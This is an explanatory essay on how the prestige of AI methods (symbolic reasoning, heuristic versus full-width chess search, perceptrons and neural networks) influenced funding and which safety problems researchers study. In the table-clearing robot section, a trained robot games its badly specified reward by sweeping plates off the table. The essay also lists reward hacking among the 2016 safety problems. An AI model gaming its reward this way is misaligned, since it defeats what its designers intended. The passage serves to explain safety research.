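# How prestige hierarchies among AI methods shaped which safety problems got studied

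## What do "principled" and "brute-force" mean in AI, and why would the labels matter for safety?

AI researchers have disagreed about methods since the field took shape in the mid-1950s, and they have ranked methods by respectability as well as performance. A principled method is one that researchers value for its basis in explicit theory, human-like reasoning or proof. "Brute force" is a critic's label for a method that gets its results mainly through computation or data, with little built-in knowledge.

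AI safety is the study of how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it. Much of the field concerns alignment, the problem of making a system pursue what its developers or users intend. Safety researchers have to imagine a particular kind of system when they think about danger, and their choice may depend on which methods their colleagues take seriously.

### The methods that researchers ranked

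Symbolic AI uses explicit symbols, rules and logical inference written by people. If a programmer writes that dirty cups belong in the dishwasher and that the blue cup is dirty, the program can infer that the blue cup belongs in the dishwasher. Allen Newell, who helped found the approach, recalled in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (1983) how sharply it broke with ordinary computing. Programmers in the 1950s measured a computation by the number of multiplications it needed, but the AI researchers were proud that their programs contained none.

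Search means trying sequences of steps until one reaches the goal. The number of possible sequences makes this difficult. With ten possible actions at each step, there are a trillion twelve-step plans. Exhaustive search goes through all of them, or as many as the computer has time for. Heuristic search uses rules of thumb to decide which steps to try first and which to skip, usually without a guarantee of finding the answer. According to Newell, it had become clear by 1965 that the main AI programs all relied on heuristic search. Some researchers then argued that intelligence lay in large stores of specialist knowledge. The programs they built still searched, except on problems that this knowledge made very easy.

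Statistical learning replaces hand-written rules with estimates from data. The historian Thomas Haigh illustrates the difference in *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, with the sentences "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana". A rule-based program can tell their grammar apart only if a programmer has encoded the fact that fruit flies exist and time flies do not. A statistical program doesn't need such facts entered by hand, because it estimates which words tend to go together from a large collection of text.

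A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units whose connection strengths are learned from examples. From the mid-1980s, Bell Labs trained such networks to read handwritten digits. The network receives the brightness of each point in the image. Each unit adds up its inputs, weighted by the connection strengths, and passes on a result, until the last units produce a guess. Over thousands of examples, the training procedure compares each guess with the right answer and adjusts every strength slightly to reduce the error. The network learns to recognize a seven without anyone writing down what one looks like. Deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, has dominated AI since the 2010s. It needs a great deal of compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system.

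Critics have at various times called exhaustive search, statistics and large neural networks "brute force." The founders of AI ranked human-like methods above these because, according to Donahue (2021), the field began from the conviction that computers would have to become more human to become more advanced.

Respectability depended on who was judging, though. Many other computer scientists in the 1950s and 1960s considered symbolic AI the unprincipled method. They thought a good program was guaranteed to solve its problem, and that a programmer who fell back on rules of thumb had not analysed the problem properly. Around 1960 the logician Hao Wang used results from mathematical logic to write a theorem-proving program that did much better than the Logic Theorist, an early AI program by Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon. According to Newell, the AI researchers answered that they wanted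 to find out how people solve such problems.

### Neats and scruffies

AI researchers called the two sides of a related quarrel "neats" and "scruffies". Engelson, Hirst and colleagues (1996), in *who first used "scruffy" and "neat"?*, an exchange on an internet newsgroup, traced the words to Roger Schank, who worked on language programs at Yale. His colleague Robert Abelson put them into print in 1981, writing that neats want things orderly and predictable while scruffies take life as it comes. In AI, neats wanted theory and proof, and scruffies built whatever worked. *Pluralizing Logics* describes the neats' ideal as a system that is sound and complete, meaning that it derives all the conclusions that follow from its premises and no others. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher who took part in the newsgroup exchange, remembered the split of the 1970s as partly one between laboratories.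 Stanford leaned towards logic and general-purpose methods. At MIT, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert led a group that thought clean general methods could not work and that a program needed a lot of knowledge about its particular subject.

Ranking AI methods as "neat" or "scruffy" differs from ranking them as principled or brute-force, partly because the quarrel between neats and scruffies mixes two questions. The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, separates them in its entry *neats vs. scruffies*: whether a program should reason as people do, and whether it should be based on logic. Schank's programs were scruffy, but their explicit hand-written knowledge about people and events put them on the principled side. Exhaustive search has the proof that a neat asks for, since it will find the best move in a finite game if it has enough time, but critics still call it brute force. Neural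 networks are harder to classify because, as Sloman observed, their designers used neat mathematics and got behaviour that was scruffy and hard to understand. Minsky (1990), in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, thought the logicians and the network builders shared one weakness. Both hoped to explain intelligence from a few assumptions, as physicists explain matter, and he thought they should have taken biology as their model instead.

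Researchers also used such labels to claim authority. In *Neat Versus Scruffy*, Poirier (2025) argues that "neat" and "scruffy" helped them legitimize some ways of designing a system and settle what counted as symbolic AI.

### How a method's standing could reach safety research

Prestige is a method's standing among researchers, apart from its measured results. It affects jobs, publication and money. The difference between standing and results is easiest to see when a technique changes its name. In the 1980s companies bought "expert systems", programs that automated decisions by applying encoded rules. After the market collapsed, Haigh writes, the same basic idea came back in the 1990s as "business logic". The rules worked about as well as before, but a connection with AI no longer won resources or respect.

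At a 1971 meeting in London, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence resolved to stop accepting papers purely about pattern recognition, the area where most researchers on learning machines then worked. Newell wrote that recognising patterns seemed almost trivial to AI researchers compared with proving theorems and playing games. He added that the decision reflected a separation that had already happened, and warned readers that he was a partisan in some of this history.

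Prestige could affect safety research through funding, forecasts and the choice of problems. Funding is the most direct influence. When AI as a whole lost its prestige after the 1980s, grants became harder to get, and graduate students and young researchers had fewer openings. Not many people will know how a method fails if few are paid to study it.

The labels also influence safety research through forecasts, though less visibly. A researcher who regards a method as a dead end will not see its successes as steps towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work that people can do, and will not think it urgent to study the method's dangers. *Conceptual issues in AI safety*, a 2018 essay, argued that a new kind of AI might arrive before the long-term dangers do and make today's technical safety work irrelevant. How much effort to put into such work should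 therefore depend on how long one expects current methods to last.

The choice of problems is the route that bears most directly on safety. Newell wrote that a scientist who adopts one class of systems also adopts intuitions about what is important and which problems can be solved. Current safety research also ties its choice of problems to a class of systems. *Discussion on the machine learning approach to AI safety* defines that approach as working on problems that should arise in advanced AI and that researchers can already investigate in present systems. This rule is sensible, but it leaves out any danger that present systems do not show. In *AI Paradigms and AI Safety*, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2020) examined research papers and media documents to see which kinds of AI the safety literature covered. They found it heavily weighted towards certain approaches and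 not forward-looking enough.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 that counted as safety research, 761 were mainly about interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. Only 37 were about agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoning agents. The counts leave out work published elsewhere, and they cannot show whether agent foundations lacked prestige or neural networks gave people more to study.

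### One robot, two sets of problems

*Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks*, a project description from the Cambridge research centre CSER, starts from the premise that the risks of AI take very different forms under different approaches. An imaginary household robot that clears the table after dinner illustrates the difference.

Engineers could build the table-clearing robot as a rule-based planner, like the 1960s robot Shakey. Shakey used its sensor readings to build a model of its surroundings, planned its actions using that model, and then tried to carry them out. The table-clearing robot would have a list of objects, a list of actions with the conditions and effects of each, and the goal of having no dishes on the table. It would search for a sequence of actions that achieves that goal.

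This robot will suffer from missing rules. It has no rule about glasses that still have wine in them, so it tips one into the dishwasher. The engineers add a rule, and the next evening the robot encounters a lit candle, which no rule covers. Minsky gave this as the reason why robots could assemble intricate machinery in constrained factories but could not help with ordinary housework, which is too varied for precise definitions. The robot will also make wrong assumptions, such as that the dishwasher door is open when a child has shut it. Sloman described a worse case. A system that must act quickly stores its conclusions for reuse, so one mistaken observation can leave false conclusions throughout its memory that are hard to find and undo. Somebody who studies this robot will take safety to mean complete rules, accurate models and perhaps a proof that no plan contains a forbidden action.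 They can at least read the program to find which rule led to the spilt wine.

Now suppose the engineers train a neural network to turn camera images into movements. They give it a reward, a numerical score, whenever the camera image shows an empty table, and the training procedure strengthens whatever behaviour raised the score. They have specified the reward badly, because sweeping the plates onto the floor raises the score fastest. They correct it and train the robot in a thousand kitchens with wooden tables, but when the robot encounters a glass table, it reaches for the reflection of a plate. When the engineers open this program to find out why, they find millions of connection strengths, which, as Haigh notes of such systems, have no documented correspondence to specific pieces of knowledge.

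The troubles of the trained robot resemble a well-known research agenda of 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), that agenda turned philosophers' worries about AGI into a technical programme with five problems:

- negative side effects, such as the broken plates;
- reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the designers wanted;
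- scalable oversight, or how to supervise a system when people cannot check everything it does;
- safe exploration, or how a system can learn by trial and error without doing damage;
- robustness to distributional shift, meaning conditions that differ from those in training.

Safe exploration hardly arises for the planner, which does not learn by trying things out. But the planner's goal, like the network's, was badly specified, since a robot could leave no dishes on the table by throwing the plates away. The planner's engineers can read the goal and the plan before the robot moves, so they would probably treat the mistake as an ordinary bug, whereas the same mistake in a network becomes the subject of a research field. The choice of method therefore largely determines which dangers researchers can see, though it does not create all of them.

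### Four tests for bias

A preference for principled methods can itself be a safety argument. The software engineer David Parnas makes it in Communications of the ACM's *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. People can use rules of thumb safely, because most people will balk when a rule suggests something stupid. A computer carries it out. Parnas therefore wants programs that someone can show to be correct in any situation that might arise, and he distrusts hand-written heuristics and trained networks alike. He would let neither robot near the table. To separate a judgement of this kind from prejudice, one can put four questions to any dismissal of a method:

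1. Was contrary evidence available at the time?
2. Did the dismissal rest on the method's appearance or on its performance?
3. Did researchers treat equal evidence equally?
4. Did opinion move when the evidence moved?

The question about availability guards against hindsight, but it can also count against a critic. Parnas wrote that character recognition remained unsolved and that conventional mathematical algorithms had outperformed neural networks in several experiments. Some twenty years earlier, in 1996, the manufacturer NCR had put Bell Labs' digit-reading networks into its commercial cheque-reading machines. Reading ten digits is much easier than reading any text in any typeface, so this did not refute him, but it was evidence he could have weighed.

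Objections to how a method looks are easy to confuse with objections to how well it performs. As a new professor, Parnas asked Newell and Robert Floyd, a pioneer of parsing, how to recognise a good topic for a doctoral thesis. Neither could answer directly, so each described a good thesis and a bad one, and Newell's good example was Floyd's bad one. The thesis presented an AI program that generated parsers, the programs that work out the grammatical structure of a text. Newell liked it because it showed AI solving a practical problem. Floyd objected that nobody could say which grammars the program could handle, and that he could prove it handled fewer than existing mathematical techniques did. He was making a claim about performance that anyone with the training could check, though it may sound like a mathematician's taste for theory.

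Wang's theorem prover raises the question of whether AI methods were judged by the same standard. If better results do not count because the program fails to think like a person, then no result could ever win the argument for it. That objection was fair from researchers studying human thought, but not from those who mainly wanted capable machines. It takes time to tell whether opinion follows the evidence, because prejudice and caution look the same until the results change. The same questions apply to methods now in favour, including the general, compute-intensive ones that Richard Sutton championed in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson".

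Researchers may also have ignored a method simply because it did not yet work, and any claim of bias has to be weighed against that explanation. Minsky said neural networks started slowly because heuristic programming advanced so fast in the 1960s that it outclassed them, and because they needed more computation and memory than was then available. He was not neutral, since he and Papert wrote the 1969 book at the centre of the dispute over perceptrons, an early type of neural network. But Haigh, who has no such stake, also writes that the training method that revived neural networks in 1986 depended on vast amounts of computing power and data.

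Low prestige can itself cause poor results. A method that nobody funds will have little to show, and its low standing will then look deserved. But prestige doesn't explain a shortage of computing power, because no change in attitude among AI researchers in 1965 could have produced the machines of 2012. The simpler explanation is therefore strong where a lack of compute held a method back, but much weaker where a method already matched its rivals on the computers of the day and still got little attention.

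## Why did computer chess lose scientific standing as its programs improved?

Computer chess allows a fairly clean comparison between a method's standing and its results, because wins, losses and ratings are hard to dispute. By 1989 the best programs had begun to beat grandmasters. That year, Donskoy and Schaeffer (1989), who had each helped write a leading program, described how chess had fallen from a prominent place in AI research to a peripheral one. Critics objected to the methods these programs used, though few denied that the programs played well. Their complaint relied on a distinction that the mathematician Claude Shannon had drawn in 1950.

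### Shannon's two types of program

A chess program cannot search every line of play to the end of the game. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Shannon estimated that there were 10^120 such lines, and that a machine calculating one every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. A program therefore has to stop early and estimate who is ahead. Shannon's formula for this, called an evaluation function, gave nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight and one for a pawn, with small adjustments for features such as weak pawns.

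Shannon's Type A program examines every sequence of legal moves to a fixed depth, which programmers now call full-width search. His Type B program examines only the moves that look promising and follows them until the position is quiet enough to evaluate, so that it does not stop halfway through an exchange of queens.

Shannon preferred Type B. He calculated that a Type A program looking three moves ahead for each side would have to evaluate about a billion positions. At a million positions a second, which he thought very optimistic, that would take over 16 minutes a move, and the program would still play weakly. Human masters considered far fewer positions. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked them to think aloud, and one master chose a move after considering only 44.

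Later writers usually reserve the phrase "brute force" for Type A, but Shannon thought that even his improved program relied too much on brute force. But he didn't want to copy human masters just for the sake of it. A computer is fast and accurate but poor at recognising situations, so he expected it to calculate more than a person would. He preferred selection mainly because he judged it more efficient, which was a sound judgement given the machines of 1950.

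### Minimax and alpha-beta

Both types choose a move by a procedure called minimax. Suppose White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. The program scores the nine resulting positions, with higher scores for positions that are better for White.

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Score if Black replies well |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1, +4, +6 | +1 |
| B | −7, +2, +8 | −7 |
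| C | −6, 0, +3 | −6 |

Move B could lead to the best score in the table, but only if Black blunders. The program assumes that Black will pick the lowest number in each row, so it plays A, the row whose lowest number is highest. In a deeper search, it works back from the last positions to the present one, taking the minimum at Black's turns and the maximum at White's.

The number of possible chess positions grows very quickly with each move. The historian Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, puts the average number of legal moves per turn at 38. That gives 1,444 positions after one move by each side, about two million after two moves each and about three billion after three.

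Alpha-beta pruning, which several researchers seem to have invented independently in the 1950s, removes most of this work. In the table, the program first scores all three replies to A, which gives A a value of +1. It then scores the first reply to B and gets −7. Black can hold White to −7 or worse after B, so B cannot beat A, and the program skips the other two replies. The first reply to C rules out C in the same way. The program makes the same choice as before after scoring five positions instead of nine. If it had started with C, it would have needed to score seven.

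With the best possible ordering of moves, a program needs to examine only about 110,000 of the three billion positions. It is as if each player had about six moves to choose from instead of 38, a figure that the Computer History Museum also gives. Real programs order moves imperfectly, so they must examine more positions.

Alpha-beta skips a move only when it has shown that the move cannot affect the choice, whereas a selective program skips moves that look bad, and some of those win the game. Shannon had warned that leaving a piece where the opponent can take it may be a very strong move, because taking the piece is often a mistake.

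### How full-width search displaced selection

Accounts differ on when programmers gave up selective search. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, dated the change to about 1969 in *AI as Sport* (1997), a book review in *Science*. He noted that the book credited the change to David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University. Ensmenger dates it to the end of the 1960s in one passage and the early 1970s in another.

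Slate and Atkin's own account, quoted at length in the Chess Programming Wiki's *Chess (Program)*, suggests that they switched to full-width search in 1973. Their program, Chess, had won the first three North American computer championships, from 1970 to 1972, with a selective search, but they were unhappy with it and expected its luck to run out in a series of humiliating blunders. After a suggestion from Peter Frey, they rewrote it to use full-width search, which they called "ostensibly a more primitive algorithm". The new version, Chess 4.0, won the August 1973 championship, and ACM's news release for the event, *Fourth United States Computer Chess Championship* (1973), lists it as their entry. The earlier date probably comes from the original program, which the team wrote in 1968 and 1969.

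Other programmers followed over the next decade. In a 1990 history of the field, Tony Marsland describes how Cray Blitz's programmers dropped selective search because the time it saved was often not worth the risk. Marsland's own selective program, Awit, still tied for second place in a 1983 championship. But he thought the fast-searching machine Belle's victory over Chaos in a 1980 play-off was perhaps the best evidence yet that deeper search could make up for a lack of chess knowledge. He added that AI researchers had not readily accepted this idea.

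Ensmenger attributes much of minimax's wide spread to factors other than its playing strength. It was easy to program. In 1976, for example, Peter Jennings fitted a chess program into 1,024 bytes of memory. Minimax also tolerated errors, and a hobbyist could alter the evaluation function without breaking anything else. Its play improved as hardware did, and tournaments and ratings made the improvement visible when much of AI had little progress to show.

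Ensmenger overstates the effect of hardware when he writes that performance rose linearly with computing power. The number of positions searched rises linearly, but search depth grows much more slowly. If each extra turn multiplies the work by six, a machine a thousand times faster searches only about four turns deeper, though those few turns still improved play a great deal. Slate and Atkin abandoned their winning selective program because they knew how badly it could play, so convenience cannot be the main reason brute-force search took over.

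### The critics' case

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI in 1965, when chess programs were still weak. He argued that a good player first notices which part of the board matters and only then begins "counting out" particular moves, whereas a program can only count. AI researchers responded by arranging a game between Dreyfus and MacHack, an MIT program, and MacHack won. Ensmenger points out that the result had little bearing on Dreyfus's argument, because he had never claimed to play well. Later research largely supported his description of human players, finding that they rarely look more than a move or two ahead and depend heavily on recognising patterns. Dreyfus was much less accurate about what a machine would need to win.

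In Britain the most damaging criticism came from James Lighthill, an applied mathematician whom the Science Research Council had asked for an outsider's view of AI. In his survey, published in Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973), he blamed many of the field's disappointments on the "combinatorial explosion", the growth in possibilities that makes the chess tree unmanageable. In theorem proving, he wrote, this growth quickly cancelled out any gain from faster computers. Programs that solved puzzles or played games succeeded only when programmers had built in a great deal of human knowledge about the particular problem.

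Lighthill thought the combinatorial explosion had defeated general methods based on pure logic too, so he was not defending elegant methods against crude ones. He was right about the chess programs he had seen, which played at amateur level, but he mistakenly treated hand-written knowledge as the only way round the explosion. In the year his survey came out, Slate and Atkin removed their hand-made move selection from the best American program and won with the revised program.

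An overview published with Lighthill's survey describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and the funding council that lasted almost a decade. The next attempt at a major programme came after a review meeting in 1982. The survey was probably not the only cause. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), citing Agar's *What is science for?* (2020), notes that the council seems to have worried about costs and strongly indicated to Lighthill what findings it expected. The loss of confidence also extended far beyond chess, since his harshest criticism concerned robots and general problem solving.

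By the 1990s critics could no longer complain that the programs were weak. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It used 480 custom chips to evaluate 200 million positions a second, two hundred times the speed that Shannon had called very optimistic. In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the fruit fly of AI, meaning that it was cheap and simple to experiment on. McCarthy returned to the comparison in *AI as Sport*, published in June 1997. He wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent the years since 1910 breeding flies to race, which would have produced some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

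McCarthy listed three features of human play that harder problems would require and that chess programmers had neglected in "substituting computer power for thought":

- choosing a few promising moves to examine, as in Shannon's Type B;
- rejecting a move by analogy with one that has already failed in a similar position, as an early Soviet program did;
- partitioning, which means analysing parts of the board separately and then considering how they interact.

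He accepted that dropping selection had made the programs stronger, but he objected on scientific grounds and proposed tournaments with severe limits on computation, perhaps one second a move on identical machines.

Some chess programmers agreed with him. In the panel papers published as *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991), Jonathan Schaeffer said that the field had a "much deserved credibility problem". He complained that programmers spent their time making a move generator ten per cent faster when they could have been building programs that learned. He also doubted that the usual methods would beat the world champion in a match for a long time. Deep Blue did it six years later with software techniques that, according to the Computer History Museum, were mostly twenty years old. Schaeffer's forecast is hard to put down to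 ignorance or snobbery, because he knew the evidence as well as anyone and had seen positions that he thought a program would misjudge even if it ran a thousand times faster.

Feng-hsiung Hsu, who helped design Deep Blue's predecessor, Deep Thought, told the same panel that chess experts had repeatedly adjusted the program's evaluation function with little benefit and had sometimes made it worse. He proposed letting experts name the important features of a position and using statistics from recorded games to set most of the weights. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Artificial Intelligence*, Frey had gone further in the 1980s and concluded that AI researchers should copy the methods of computer chess, not the other way round.

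Besides the dislike of brute force, chess had low standing because it was a game. In the 1970s McCarthy explained to a manager at DARPA, the US military research agency, how a student's chess program could contribute to the general problem of recognising complex patterns. The manager accepted the argument but asked that the student not acknowledge the agency's support. The student was doing the kind of research McCarthy wanted, but its connection to a game still made it an embarrassment. Commercial secrecy did further harm. In a 1989 talk, *The Fruitfly on the Fly*, McCarthy complained that the people who built chess programs were mostly sportsmen or businessmen with little reason to publish their methods.

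### What happened in Go

McCarthy's complaint included a testable prediction about Go, in which a player may have hundreds of legal moves because the board has 361 points. He wrote in 1997 that Go programs were weak because partitioning was "absolutely necessary" for the game and nobody knew how to make computers do it well. In the 1989 talk he had said that a program should first identify small groups of stones and search each group separately. On the 1991 panel, David Wilkins similarly predicted that a successful symbolic Go program would have to plan and to search with particular goals in mind.

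Full-width search did fail in Go, as they expected, but the programs that succeeded did not divide up the board. From 2006 the leading ones used Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many partly random games from the current position and gives more of them to the moves that have done well so far. This brought Go programs to a strong amateur level. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined this search with neural networks. One network suggested promising moves and another estimated from the whole board who would win. Its designers wrote no procedure for splitting the position into groups, and nobody had to understand how to do this first, though the networks may have learned something similar.

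But McCarthy was right that a Go program would have to ignore most legal moves. AlphaGo was selective in Shannon's sense, though it learned which moves to consider from examples and practice. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, used one learning method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. It won a chess match against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, while searching about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's roughly 70 million. This supports McCarthy's claim that a program could play at champion level with far less calculation than Deep Blue. However, AlphaZero needed thousands of specialised processors for its training, so much of the computation had moved from playing to training.

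Selective search also still has its old weakness. Plaskett's Puzzle is a famous chess problem whose 15-move solution includes promoting a pawn to something other than a queen. Stockfish solves it much more efficiently than Leela Chess Zero, a program modeled on AlphaZero.

The critics who said that the chess method would not generalise were right about Deep Blue's chips and about full-width search in Go, but they were wrong about search in general. Schaeffer himself listed iterative deepening as a chess technique that worked on other problems. A program using it searches one level deep, then two, then three, and uses each result to guide the next search. Hsu's approach was also useful outside chess. He used data and computation to settle what experts had tried to write down, and Sutton later used chess to illustrate that lesson in "The Bitter Lesson".

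The complaint that chess programs taught researchers little about human thought has held up. Newell, Shaw and Simon had wanted a program that made good moves for the right reasons, but tournament programmers gave up that aim. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) defined the scientific goal of AI as a systematic theory of intelligent processes wherever they occur. Deep Blue's victory did not provide such a theory, although it was useful to learn that a machine could play superb chess without anything like human understanding.

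Michie returned to the matter in "Brute Force in Chess and Science", a chapter in the same 1990 book as Marsland's history. He worried that a machine might find strategies that worked but that no one could explain, and he suggested that science would face the same problem, for instance in predicting the shapes of proteins. In 2020 DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold predicted many of those shapes accurately without giving biologists a theory of how proteins fold.

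## Did the leaders of AI end the funding of neural networks in the 1960s?

Chess programs won more games as their standing fell, so poor results can't explain the fall. The decline of neural networks is harder to explain, because in the 1960s they lost standing, money and researchers at about the time their results stalled. According to a popular history, two leaders of symbolic AI, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, killed the field with their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. In *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, Olazaran (1991) examined that story by interviewing people on both sides, including Minsky, Papert, the builders of rival machines and two officials who had worked for the Navy's research office.

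### The perceptron and its limit

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, designed the perceptron in the late 1950s as a model of how a brain might learn. His first machine, the Mark 1, filled a room and had 400 light sensors. Fixed, largely random wiring connected the sensors to 512 "association units", which fed eight output units through connections with adjustable strengths, called weights. A small motor turned a dial to set each weight.

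An output unit adds up the weights of its active inputs and fires if the total reaches a threshold. A trainer then supplies the right answer. If the unit fired when it shouldn't have, the machine lowers the weight of every active input by a fixed amount. If it didn't fire when it should have, the machine raises those weights. If the unit was correct, the machine leaves the weights unchanged.

Suppose a unit with two inputs has to fire only when both are on. Its threshold is 1.5, its weights start at 0 and 1.5, and each correction is 0.5.

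| Inputs that are on | Total | Response | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second only | 1.5 | Fires, wrongly | 0 and 1 |
| Both | 1 | Silent, wrongly | 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Second only | 1.5 | Fires, wrongly | 0.5 and 1 |
| Both | 1.5 | Fires, rightly | 0.5 and 1 |

Either input alone now gives a total below 1.5, so the unit has learned the task. Rosenblatt showed in 1960 that if some set of weights solves the problem, the procedure always finds one after a finite number of corrections. Minsky did not believe this at first, and later said how much he admired Rosenblatt for guessing it.

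For some problems no such weights exist. The simplest is "exclusive or", or XOR, where the unit has to fire when exactly one of its two inputs is on. The threshold must be above zero, or the unit would fire with both inputs off. Each weight must reach the threshold by itself, so that the unit fires when only that input is on. But then the two weights add up to at least twice the threshold, so the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are on.

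One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. Both inputs have a weight of 1, and the output unit has a threshold of 0.5. The extra unit, now called a hidden unit, fires only when both inputs are on and then subtracts 2 from the output unit's total. The total is 1 when only one input is on, so the output unit fires, and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 when both are on, so it doesn't fire.

Network researchers knew all this well before 1969. J. K. Hawkins described the XOR problem and the remedy in a 1961 review, and added that nobody had found a general way to train the hidden layers. Rosenblatt's 1962 book listed fifteen unsolved problems. His machine treated two figures as similar if they covered the same sensors, so it could not recognize that squares on the left and right had the same shape. He called separating a figure from its background one of the two most baffling obstacles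 to further progress.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

Minsky and Papert analysed perceptrons in which each association unit takes input from only a small part of the picture. Without some such limit the problem is trivial, since a single unit that covered the whole picture could compute the answer by itself. They then asked how much of the picture the units must cover for various tasks. Telling whether the number of dark points is odd or even requires at least one unit that covers the entire picture. Telling whether a figure is all in one piece requires units that cover more points as the picture grows. On a grid of 100 by 100 points, some units must cover many hundreds.

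Their simplest proof about connected figures repeats the XOR contradiction on a larger scale. It uses a long figure in two pieces. A change at either end joins the pieces, but making both changes separates them again. Each change alone must add enough to the total to make the machine output "connected". Because no association unit takes input from both ends, the two increases add together when both changes are made, and the machine still outputs "connected" though the figure is in two pieces.

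These proofs apply only to perceptrons with one trainable layer, however long they are trained. Networks with more trainable layers can, as Hawkins had noted, compute any logical function. For those networks, Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement" that the extension would be "sterile". They described confirming or rejecting this judgement as an important research problem and allowed that somebody might find a powerful learning theorem.

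Specialists disagreed even about the significance of what *Perceptrons* had proved. David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that people are also bad at the tasks the theorems covered. The book's cover shows two patterns, and a reader can hardly tell which one is connected. Minsky and Papert pointed out that an ordinary computer program does these tasks easily. The theorems were therefore strong evidence against the perceptron as an engineering device, but little evidence against it as a model of human sight, which is what Rosenblatt had wanted it to be. Block also complained that no enthusiast regarded the one-layer machine, the version they had studied first, as typical.

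### Who paid, and when the attack began

The Office of Naval Research (ONR) paid for the Mark 1. Marvin Denicoff, who worked there, told Olazaran that in the 1960s the ONR could offer sums of about $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA, now called DARPA, could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions. ARPA supplied about 75% of American funding for AI in the ten years from 1964, and it concentrated the money on a few laboratories, chiefly at MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon. According to *This week in The History of AI*, ARPA gave MIT a $2.2 million grant in June 1963 for Project MAC, a computing project that included Minsky's AI group.

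Denicoff gave his figure for the Navy from memory, and another witness contradicts it. Richard O'Brien, who headed Rosenblatt's division at Cornell University, said in 1971 that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until recently. The two men may have been counting funding for different work, because Rosenblatt also ran projects on memory in rats and on detecting planets around other stars. O'Brien blamed the loss of funding on the Mansfield Amendment, which required research in the 1970 defence budget to have direct military relevance.

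Neither account gives the book as the cause. Denicoff said he knew "for a fact" that Rosenblatt was failing to attract more money well before it appeared, which he attributed to the lack of a large practical pay-off. Marshall Yovits, who had been responsible for the perceptron grant at ONR, thought a large machine would have been pointless with the electronics of the day. He also recalled that Rosenblatt never received a security clearance because he had been involved in a peace movement during the Korean War. Some naval support seems to have continued after the book appeared. Rosenblatt was still reporting to ONR in March 1971, four months before he died in a sailing accident (Rosenblatt, 1971, *Final Summary Report on Contract NONR 401-40 Cognitive Systems Research Program*).

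Minsky and Papert's campaign began long before 1969. Minsky and Rosenblatt, who had been at school together, argued at conferences from the late 1950s. When Papert arrived at MIT in 1963, he and Minsky decided to work out exactly what perceptrons could not do. Minsky told Olazaran that network researchers "were trying to get money to build bigger machines" that did not seem to be going anywhere. Also in 1963, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman left neural networks out of *Computers and Thought*, the main collection of early AI papers, on the grounds that the approach had made barely discernible progress.

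In *One AI or Many?* (1988), Papert admitted that there was "some hostility" behind the research in *Perceptrons*, partly, he wrote, because money and effort were going into misleading attempts to apply networks to practical problems. He denied having tried to kill the field, and said that more than half of the book reported findings in the perceptron's favour. In his view, AI researchers were looking for one mechanism that would explain all intelligence, so they took a study of what networks were good for as proof that networks were bad. Minsky had sounded less regretful in a 1981 interview with *The New Yorker*. He said that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before the book and that it "put a stop to those". He thought the book had been too thorough and had left students nothing to do.

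The best evidence that the book affected funding is a 1988 study in which DARPA wrote that it had largely abandoned neural networks after Minsky and Papert's criticism, in favour of symbolic methods that looked more promising. But DARPA wrote this nearly twenty years later, when it was preparing to fund neural networks again. The claim also fits poorly with Denicoff's recollection that Rosenblatt never managed to get any money from ARPA.

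### Why the other groups left

Two other American groups built large neural networks in the early 1960s, and both had given up by about 1966. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University had its own learning rule, published in the same year as Rosenblatt's, but it worked for only one layer. Widrow told Olazaran that he had repeatedly tried to train networks with several adjustable layers and could not imagine how to do it. Meanwhile, the same rule was working very well in antennas that learned to ignore interference, and engineers later used it to cancel echoes on telephone lines. Widrow moved to this more successful work. After neural networks became unpopular, his group also changed the meaning of "adaline", the name of its basic device, from "adaptive linear neuron" to "adaptive linear element".

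The other group, led by Charles Rosen at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), had started after a visit from Rosenblatt in about 1959. Its members also failed to train a second layer. Nils Nilsson, one of them, thought by 1965 or 1966 that they had gone about as far as they could. Their grant was also running out. They hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach them the programming language of symbolic AI, and proposed the robot Shakey to ARPA. Rosen said that selling the idea took up to two years, partly because some of the people they had to persuade disliked perceptrons. He also said that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". SRI's change of direction supports both explanations, because the technical problem was real and the group's past work on perceptrons counted against it with funders.

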